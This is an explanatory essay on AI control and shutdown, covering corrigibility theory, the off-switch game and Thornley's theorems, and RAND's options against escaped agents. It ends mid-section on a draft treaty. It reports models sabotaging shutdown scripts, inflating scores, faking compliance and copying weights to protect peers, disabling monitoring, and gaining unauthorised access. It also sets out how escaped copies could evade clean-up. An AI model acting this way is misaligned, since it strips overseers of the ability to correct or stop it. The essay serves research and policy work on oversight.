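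Continuing competition might not leave the future open, because it could fill the galaxy with the most aggressive and hard-working beings, which do little except strive for resources. The alternative is a world that stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because somebody deliberately protected it. Rivalry between misaligned agents could give people occasional opportunities, if a losing side wanted human allies, but it would also push every side to use land and energy for weapons and compute instead of for people.

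In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson criticises the philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* makes a case much like that of Finnveden and colleagues. Hanson objects that an immortal agent need not have stable values or control the world. Biologists until recently thought that bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change a great deal. Hanson thinks the takeover the argument needs could only come from a "foom", in which one AI improves itself so fast that it leaves everybody else behind, and he doubts this will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

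The objection about immortality is right, but it addresses only part of the 2022 paper's argument, which also relies on resets, testing and overwhelming force. The objection about takeover is stronger. Finnveden and colleagues mostly start from an institution that already dominates the world, so their work gives no reason to think such an institution is more likely to arise. The possibility of meeting aliens in a billion years doesn't help either side on whether an order could last for millions.

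Hanson later conceded part of the argument in *Beware Competent World Govt*. He writes that world governments of the kinds we know probably wouldn't last long, but that he had overlooked the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. He was thinking of futarchy, a proposed system of government that would choose policies through betting markets. A government of capable misaligned AI agents seems to fit his worrying case at least as well.

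Writers also disagree about whether the next few decades are special. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which takes shape easily until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious that history goes from early plasticity to later rigidity, or that society is especially plastic now. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, doubts that all influence over AI has to come early. People might spend a long time watching how AI systems behave and rewarding what they like. That seems plausible while people still have rewards to offer.

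MacAskill's own estimate has become fairly modest. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in how good the future will be. Most of that third comes from events other than extinction or AI taking power from people. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists some of them, such as the settlement of space and the first immortal beings, though MacAskill says there that he isn't very confident they will occur.

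Most of these objections are about whether one particular set of values could last, but people could stay powerless even if it didn't. Human values have changed enormously over the past 5,000 years, and human empires have repeatedly destroyed each other, but none of this has given chimpanzees back control of a forest. There is no special reason for misaligned agents' values to drift towards what people want, and a war between the agents could leave a different set of them in control. To regain power, people would have to survive, keep or relearn the necessary skills, and find a moment when the agents were too weak to stop them. The chance of this happening in a given year could be much smaller than the chance of one regime of agents replacing another. Karnofsky makes a related point after dropping lock-in from his argument, which is that this could still be people's last chance to shape the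 move to a world run by something very unlike them.

### Why extinction is different

Finnveden and colleagues count human extinction as a lock-in event. It requires none of the mechanisms they describe for keeping an order stable for millions of years, because it has to happen only once and leaves nobody to rebel. It would last even if the AI agents later forgot their goals, disagreed with each other or stopped running. They would stop running soon afterwards if, for example, they killed everyone before robots could maintain the power stations. Frozen embryos or stored DNA wouldn't change this unless something remained that was able and willing to raise children.

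For anyone who thinks misaligned agents might kill everybody, this removes the fifth condition, permanence, from the argument. The earlier conditions are still just as hard to meet, and killing everybody is a demanding requirement. A catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people would leave about 8 million, which is within the usual range of estimates for the world population when farming began. If the agents then broke down, the survivors' descendants could in principle rebuild. To prevent that, the agents would have to last, which would again require working hardware, stable goals and some way to avoid fighting each other.

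## The shutdown problem: would agents let themselves and each other be switched off?

Before AI agents could establish a permanent order, they would have to get through a period when people could still switch them off. Unlike a program that sorts invoices, an agent that plans ahead might try to prevent this, because it can't finish its work once it has stopped. Researchers have been trying for over a decade to design capable agents that have no reason to interfere with shutdown.

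### What a corrigible agent must do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask for more than obedience to a stop command. In their account, a corrigible agent must:

- tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them
- not manipulate or deceive the programmers
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault
- preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

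An agent whose goal differs from the one its programmers intended still gains by hiding the difference, even if they penalise it for deceiving people or blocking the off switch. The penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that don't fit their definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They want an agent that has no reason to search for loopholes.

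Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its goal so that it keeps learning from people, but such an agent could still resist correction. Suppose programmers tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

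### What should shutdown be worth?

Soares and colleagues study a simple case in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They look for a scoring rule under which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its normal work well.

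The second and third criteria conflict. Suppose an agent expects 100 points if it finishes its work, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button first. For 5 points' worth of effort, it can either reassure its programmers, which cuts that chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. If it is shut down, the agent gets a fixed number of points, whatever it did beforehand.

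| Points for shutdown | Leave people alone | Reassure them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | **90.5** | 54.5 |
| 100 | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 | 125 | 100.5 | **144.5** |

The agent leaves people alone only if shutdown is worth between about 89 and 101 points. If the agent loses only 0.1 points by influencing them, that range shrinks to between 99.8 and 100.03. Designers therefore have to set the reward for shutdown more precisely for a more persuasive agent, and they have to know how much the agent values its work. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that a low enough reward makes an agent resist the button and a high enough one makes it seek the button. Seeking shutdown can be dangerous too, because an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

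Setting the two payoffs equal is called utility indifference. It removes the incentive to influence the programmers, but an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into its successors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that such an agent might even gain slightly by using the button's parts or computing resources for something else.

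According to *Human Control* (2023), no algorithm developed by then met all the criteria. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method that meets four of the five, with an extension for the criterion about new agents. In outline, the agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could refuse a correction without penalty, and receives that amount when it accepts. Developers can apply the method to any goal, so they don't have to get the goal right first.

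*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) takes the opposite approach and proposes AI that wants to shut down. If such a system escaped human control and reached its own off-button, it would press the button instead of gathering resources. If it can't reach the button, the danger that Soares and colleagues identified remains. With large numbers of agents, it also matters whether each one wants to stop only itself, because a copy that switches itself off leaves the rest running.

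### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about what a person wants can lead an agent to let that person switch it off, if the agent is trying to serve the person and treats their decisions as information. In the game, an agent considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose it and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

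Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Its choices have these expected values:

- **Acting:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- **Stopping:** 0.
- **Deferring to a perfect judge:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

The agent does best by deferring, because the human will allow the action if it is good and prevent it if it is bad. Deferring helps only because the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. If the switch went off at random, the agent would do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and stopping.

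Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 14e. That is still better than stopping as long as e is below about 43%. But the agent becomes much less tolerant of human error as it gets more confident:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Highest human error rate at which it defers |
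|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

If the agent is 99% confident that its action is good, deferring to a human who never errs is worth only 0.2 more than acting. If the human errs with probability e, deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the agent defers only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time.

Sometimes an agent is right not to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also consider a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the problem for any pattern of human error. In each case, the result depends on how reliable the agent thinks people are compared with itself. Agents that learn more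 and make fewer mistakes will therefore have good reason to defer less.

The off-switch game also assumes that the agent wants what the human wants. An agent with a misaligned goal learns nothing useful from the human's judgement if the human judges by a standard the agent doesn't care about. The game is therefore most relevant to agents that mean well but may be mistaken.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

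Carey shows that errors in such an agent's model of what people value can be enough to remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Suppose the agent that is 99% sure its action is good also thinks people err 5% of the time, and the human tells it to stop. Either the action is good and the human is wrong (0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495), or the action is bad and the human is right (0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095). The agent concludes the action is still about 84% likely to be good. Going ahead is then worth about +5, so the agent ignores the command.

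If a mistake in training produced the 99%, every copy would share that mistake and explain away the human's objection in the same way.

Copies could also make each other more confident. Suppose an agent is 90% sure and asks two copies, which both agree. If it treats them as independent advisers who are right 90% of the time, its odds rise from 9:1 to 729:1, or 99.9%. It then tolerates a human error rate of only about 0.3%, down from 18%, even though the copies added no new evidence.

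Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how similarly copies of a model can behave. When 30 agents running on the same model started building a game together, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different information and run on different models, but a company that runs its whole operation on one model loses much of that variety.

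### Thornley's theorems

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems to help explain why it is so hard to make a useful agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. They suggest that agents that choose in ways most decision theorists would call reasonable will often try to stop the button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

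A useful agent has to care about the results of its work, so it will usually have a preference between two futures, such as stopping today with a little done and running for a month with a lot done. It then has a reason to take actions that make the preferred future more likely. An agent could be exactly indifferent between the two, but any small change to either future would give it a preference.

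The third theorem is about patience. Suppose an agent produces one unit of value a day and values each day at 90% of the day before. Running forever is worth 10 units to it, and stopping after today is worth 1, so it would give up as many as 9 units to keep running. If it values each day at 99% of the day before, it would give up as many as 99 units, and at 99.9%, as many as 999. Developers want agents that can work on long projects, which requires patience, but a more patient agent would give up more to avoid being shut down.

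Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of futures. Someone choosing between a medical and a musical career may have no preference, and may still have none if the medical career paid an extra $100 a year. This differs from indifference, because someone who valued the two careers exactly equally would prefer medicine with the extra $100. Thornley wants agents to lack preferences in this way between futures in which they run for different lengths of time, but to have normal preferences between futures in which they run for the same length of time.

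Suppose an agent might run for one day or ten, and can spend 2 units of value to make the longer run more likely:

| | Leave the button alone | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of running for ten days | 50% | 90% |
| Value if it runs for one day | 10 | 8 |
| Value if it runs for ten days | 100 | 98 |
| Ordinary expected value | 55 | 89 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because its expected payoff is 89 if it resists and 55 if it leaves the button alone. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Leaving the button alone is better whether the agent runs for one day (10 against 8) or ten (100 against 98), so it won't resist to change the odds of shutdown. It can still work hard for however long it runs.

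Thornley and colleagues train such agents by reducing the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length of run. They tested this in small grid worlds where agents collected coins and could press a button to delay the end of the run. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs at random while still collecting coins effectively. This shows that the method works on simple agents, but it is much weaker evidence about a language-model agent that has learned thousands of other habits, some of which may favour finishing a job no matter what.

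### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether language models would interfere with a shutdown to finish a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The model could edit the script, although nobody had suggested doing so.

When the models had no instruction to accept shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3. When the researchers told models to allow themselves to be shut down, o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs and OpenAI's codex-mini in 12, while models from Anthropic and Google complied.

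Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to work through the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from doing so, but not which mattered more. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority even if problems remained, interference fell to zero in the models they tested. They concluded that the models were probably trying to follow confusing instructions rather than trying to survive.

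Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, varying the wording. Clearer instructions generally reduced interference, but some models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, still interfered with shutdown, in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models interfered more when the prompt suggested they would never run again. They were also less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

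The follow-up weakens the claim that ambiguous instructions fully explain the behavior, but it doesn't show that the models have a drive for self-preservation. Training rewards models for completing tasks, and a model that has learned to remove obstacles may treat a shutdown script as another obstacle, like a missing file. That tendency is harder for a developer to fix than an unclear instruction. The sensitivity to wording is also a problem, because people giving an emergency stop command won't have time to test several versions.

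Real safeguards have also failed. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had disabled parts of an internal monitoring system (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*).

### Do models protect other models?

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would protect another AI agent from shutdown without being asked. A model learned how well it had worked with the other agent, its peer, and then received an ordinary office task on which the peer's future depended.

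In one task, the model graded a year of financial results. The figures showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines called for a C, but a C would shut down the peer responsible. In another, the model had to score 20 of the peer's answers, and it could edit a file that controlled whether a failing score led to shutdown. In a third, it had to move recent files off a server that was about to close. The peer's weights were too old to qualify, so the model was supposed to leave them behind.

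All eight models sometimes protected the peer, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They inflated scores, changed the shutdown setting, behaved differently when they thought nobody was watching, or copied the weights elsewhere. The rates reached 99% with cooperative peers, and models sometimes protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative. They also protected themselves more when a peer was present.

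An outside replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the models and found the same general pattern, but the size of the effect was less reliable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original setup, possibly because Google had changed the model or how it was served.

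The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection didn't differ significantly between humans and AIs, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs. The models may have learned from human writing that it is wrong to harm a colleague who has treated you well. But lying to protect other agents makes a group of them just as hard to shut down, whether the motive is kindness or loyalty.

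Greater capability had no consistent effect on peer protection. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected peers less. Giving a model more time to reason increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and had no clear effect in the newer Kimi K3. When Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it almost always acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification.

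Safety training may change the form of the behaviour more than the amount. The replication compared three stages in the training of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B. The combined rate of misbehaviour changed little, from 16.3 to 17.5 to 15.1, but the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 while the rate of pretending to comply rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A test for weight copying alone would have shown a large improvement. The comparison covered only one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

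Some Claude models openly refused the task because they considered the peer's shutdown unethical. Refusal still gets in the way of a shutdown, but a person can see it and use another tool, whereas an inflated score may go unnoticed.

These experiments leave out the most capable models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Also, the model that decided whether its peer was shut down had only an unimportant task of its own. To test what copies do when their tasks conflict, Anthropic had three copies of the same model each rewrite a program in a different language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies soon assumed that someone was obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's processes, sometimes disguising the scripts as harmless system tools.

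Copies are evidently willing to switch each other off in some circumstances. The newer Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the truces, agents removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in, as developers would want. But the same skill at settling disputes would also help agents pursue a shared goal that people rejected. In another of Anthropic's experiments, competing sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

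### When each agent stops but the work goes on

Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often don't carry over from individual agents to groups. Shutdown is a clear example, because the 2015 criteria cover an agent's own shutdown button and any new agents it builds, but not peers that are already running.

Thornley's proposal has a similar gap. Suppose an agent will stop after ten days whatever it does. Working alone, it would produce 100 units of value, and a colleague would add 30. If protecting the colleague from shutdown reduces the total by 2 units, the result is 128 instead of 100. The agent runs for the same length of time either way, so the proposal leaves it free to prefer protecting the colleague. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs can therefore still care how long others run. Developers could try to treat the whole group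 as a single agent, but they would have to decide which agents belong to it.

A group of agents can also keep a project going without any of them resisting shutdown. An agent that receives a stop command might save its notes, tell another agent where they are, and then shut down. OpenAI's agents passed work to each other in this way in July 2026. Ordinary companies want the same thing from their software, so that they don't lose work when one machine fails. To stop a project, people have to stop every agent that can pick it up and also deal with the shared files.

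Stopping everything at once is expensive when people depend on the agents. Suppose a bank uses 5,000 agents to handle payments. A day's stoppage would cost €20 million, and leaving misaligned agents running would cost €400 million, so the bank should stop them if it thinks the chance of misalignment is above 5%. If it gives the agents so much more work that a stoppage would cost €200 million, the threshold rises to 50%. The possible damage would probably grow too, which would lower the threshold again. But a manager may well wait for stronger evidence, because the cost of stopping is certain and immediate, while the damage may never happen.

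An agent's willingness to accept shutdown is reassuring only if people are also willing to shut it down. Suppose that in the off-switch game, people are so reluctant to press the switch that they never stop any action, good or bad. For the agent that is 99% sure, deferring and acting are then both worth 9.7, so it loses nothing by leaving the switch in place.

The bank could make a shutdown less disruptive by keeping trained staff and practising on a few agents at a time. This would test whether people can cope, but in a real emergency, stopping a few agents at a time would give the others a chance to take over the stopped agents' work. Agents that have already spread to other people's computers are even harder to stop, which is the subject of RAND's assessment of emergency measures.

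### Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Anthropic ran a much larger team under tight restrictions. The team of 1,000 agents had to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic had already produced such a proof once, with fewer agents and a human guide. This time one agent led the other 999, and they finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them.

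Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. An automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The agents shared a code repository and a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. All their outside connections, including calls to the Claude model, went through a single gateway.

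This setup avoids several problems with stopping a group of agents. An agent can't take its next step without calling the model, so closing the gateway should stop all 1,000 at once. The agents had an official place to share notes, which gave them less reason to create a hidden one and gave Anthropic a record to inspect. Nobody outside the experiment depended on the proof, so stopping early would have done little harm.

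Martin and colleagues call it a toy experiment and say that no single layer of defence is enough. The controls limit what agents can do, but they don't show whether the agents would accept shutdown if they could avoid it. The software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. Proving a theorem also requires no internet access, whereas agents that pay suppliers or answer customers need some outside connection.

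Sandboxes can also be misconfigured. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models should have had no internet access, but an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Better isolation deals with the security problem, but the two faults would remain in every copy of the model, including those that people have good reason to connect to the internet.

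## RAND's assessment of emergency measures: could escaped agents be removed?

Anthropic could stop its 1,000 theorem-proving agents by closing one gateway, but agents that had spread to other people's computers around the world would have no such gateway and no single owner who could switch them off. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do in that case.

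Vermeer assumes that the rogue AI has spread worldwide or soon will, that it can keep running without people to maintain it, and that the authorities have concluded that a catastrophe is likely and imminent. The paper covers only technical measures that might work globally, at short notice and without other countries' help. It therefore leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres and any attempt to deter the AI or persuade it to stop.

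### Electromagnetic pulses

One emergency measure would be to explode a nuclear warhead high above the Earth to destroy the computers that the AI runs on. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which causes a sudden voltage in wires and circuits below. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and ruin the small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce that to about 50 volts, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid than to the computers, and people need the grid at least as much as the AI does.

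Each explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, to more than three-quarters of the maximum strength. It would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The United States could launch the warheads alone, but the launch would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and they might retaliate.

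Vermeer doubts that this option is viable. Nobody can find out how well it would work without trying it, and it makes sense only if it would hurt the AI more than it would hurt the people fighting the AI. An AI with backups and shielded robots might recover before those people did.

### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop the agents from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three targets:

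| Target | Who would have to act | What agents could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States | Routes through smaller and private networks |
| The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Saved copies of the directory, or the numerical addresses themselves |
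| Exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Satellites, private links and connections within countries |

The directory of website names is probably the easiest target, but these names exist mainly for people's convenience, so losing them might hardly affect a capable agent. Disabling the 10–20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but it would never stop all of it. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in the time available.

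Any of these measures could also disrupt banking, traffic control, emergency services and the armed forces. None would remove any copies of the agents, so people would still have to find and delete them, and organise that work without the internet.

### Using AI to hunt AI

Vermeer's third option is to release software that spreads the way the agents do. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the agents need. It would also slow those computers down for everyone else. Ideally it could be switched off after the crisis, but the agents might find the off switch and use it first.

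The other version is a "hunter/killer AI" that would track down the agents and delete them. To beat agents that adapt, it might need as much independence as they have, and people could then lose control of it too. People could give it whole data centres to run on, which would be an important advantage over agents limited to the computing power they could steal.

One country could release either tool without lengthy negotiations, and both would do less damage than a pulse or an internet shutdown. Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work, but they remain highly speculative. Vermeer suggests combining the options, with hunters first, then an internet shutdown, and pulses as a last resort. The timing would be difficult because hunters travel over the internet, so shutting it down too early would strand them.

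Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. This judgement is preliminary and concerns an extreme case. Agents that still depended on people for maintenance would be easier to outlast.

### The one per cent that survives

Suppose there are 100,000 copies, and a clean-up removes 99% of them. If the remaining 1,000 double every week, they need to grow a hundredfold to recover. Since 2^6.64 is about 100, this takes 6.64 weeks. A more thorough clean-up buys surprisingly little time:

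| Share removed | Copies left | Time to return to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 6.6 weeks |
| 99.9% | 100 | 10.0 weeks |
| 99.99% | 10 | 13.3 weeks |
| All but one copy | 1 | 16.6 weeks |

Repeating the clean-up works much better. If each weekly sweep removes 99% of the copies, the second leaves about 20 and the third leaves fewer than one on average. But this assumes that every sweep has the same chance of finding every copy. If 500 copies are on computers that the sweeps never reach, they can grow back to 100,000 in under eight weeks once the sweeps stop.

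Weekly doubling is only an illustration. In the replication tests described earlier, a chain of copies spread much faster, but onto machines that the researchers had made easy to break into. Growth also depends on available hardware. If the available computers could run only 5,000 copies, the 1,000 surviving copies would reach that limit in a little over two weeks and stop multiplying. If scarce hardware instead slowed doubling to once every four weeks, returning to 100,000 would take about six months. Limits on compute give defenders more time and fewer copies to find, but don't remove the copies that remain. Fixing the security flaws in each computer as defenders clean it would help in the same way.

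*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into containment, which stops agents from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes them. Lifting the restrictions before neutralisation is complete would largely restore the original problem. Agents might also leave dormant copies on consumer devices, ready to restart when conditions are better for them. The surest remedies are to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the hardware, but Gruetzemacher doubts that people would accept either unless the damage was already close to existential. Gruetzemacher was a reviewer of Vermeer's paper, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

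### Cheaper responses come earlier

At the same weekly doubling rate, ten escaped copies would take about 13 weeks to become 100,000. After four weeks there would be only 160, and people could try much less destructive measures. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange these as a ladder, from the most precise to the most costly:

| Response | Who acts | How it could fail |
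|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the AI | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Revoke credentials and disconnect accounts | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's hardware |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, and a court order takes time |
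| Cut its network connections | Several network companies | They miss one connection |
| Cut its electricity | The utility or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses hardware abroad |

A capable agent could cause several of these failures at once, for example by falsifying the monitoring records and deceiving the people who would order the shutdown.

The early steps depend on speed. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping tests about five and a half hours after the alert. A newer procedure requires them to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The software company MuleSoft sells a tool that can block the credentials of one agent or of a company's entire account.

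Emergency measures don't help if nobody notices the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught only eight every time.

Cutting a data centre's power is a less reliable backstop than it sounds. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do so quickly enough. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues also limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly move elsewhere, because cutting the power is unlikely to work on those that can.

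Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and to deliberate resistance. In an accident, such as many agents reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers could pause everything, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. A breaker that failed should leave the systems disconnected. If agents resisted, officials would increase restrictions step by step and lift each one only after verifying that it was safe. The last step, shutting down power and production, could cause shortages of food, water and medicine affecting billions of people.

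Making a shutdown less harmful would also make leaders more willing to order one. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes that companies keep weaker, safer models ready to take over temporarily. The bank in the earlier example could then keep making payments, perhaps more slowly, while it stopped its 5,000 agents.

### Who may give the order?

China was early to include AI in national emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, but this doesn't show that officials know how to remove escaped agents.

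The UK government's register of AI risks includes loss of control, the security minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. But in June an MP pointed out that the government had no power to shut down a dangerous data centre, and proposed an amendment to create that power as a last resort, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to models in a crisis, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

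Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In late November, one of the sponsors, Ted Lieu, was still trying to pass the bill before the new Congress took office, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) warns that kill switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what they may shut off and when. The bill applies to developers, who may no longer control the hardware by the time somebody orders a shutdown.

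In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior US national security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. One of the participants' main needs was to identify who was behind the attack, since officials who blame another country might retaliate against it while the agents keep spreading. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes an attendee of a separate simulation who said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the events in it.

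### Do large models need hardware that people can find?

One reason escaped agents might be removable is that the most dangerous ones may also be the hardest to hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of fast memory, which takes about eight top-end AI chips. If each group of eight chips could run 50 copies at once, 100,000 copies would need 16,000 chips. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, they would use 16 megawatts, about as much as a small town. The owners, who pay for that electricity, would probably notice if the chips stopped doing their usual work.

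Smaller models weaken this argument. One of the Qwen models that copied itself in Palisade's tests has 27 billion weights. At half a byte per weight, it takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming computer. Agents of that size could hide among millions of ordinary machines, and cutting the power to data centres wouldn't shut them down. They are also less capable than the largest models, so they might be a lasting nuisance without being able to overrule a government. Their limited ability will offer less protection if developers keep making small models more capable.

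Even large models need scarce hardware only while running. A terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary disk, so a large agent could survive a clean-up as a stored file until a person or a smaller agent loaded it again. Colgan and colleagues note that the places that could run a dangerous model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

An agent's behaviour can stay hidden even when its hardware is visible. In an example from Colgan and colleagues, an agent runs on rented machines in a known data centre, under a genuine customer's account, and breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks. Its owner could find the machines at once, but has no reason to look because the logs the agent shows them appear normal.

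In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence could stop an agent even if nobody knew where the chip was. Axios reports that existing versions of the technology would need to be much harder to tamper with, and that countries would have to ensure that all cutting-edge chips included it. Older chips without the lock would still run any software that users or intruders loaded onto them.

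## A draft treaty to stop AI systems from gaining that reach

People may be unable to remove highly capable agents once they have spread, so some researchers want governments to stop anyone from building them. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of misaligned AI, published a draft treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They define superintelligence as any AI so far beyond people in cognitive ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The premise, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues want a halt until the problem is solved, and they think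 that could take decades.

### What the treaty would require

The draft measures a training run by its total number of operations:

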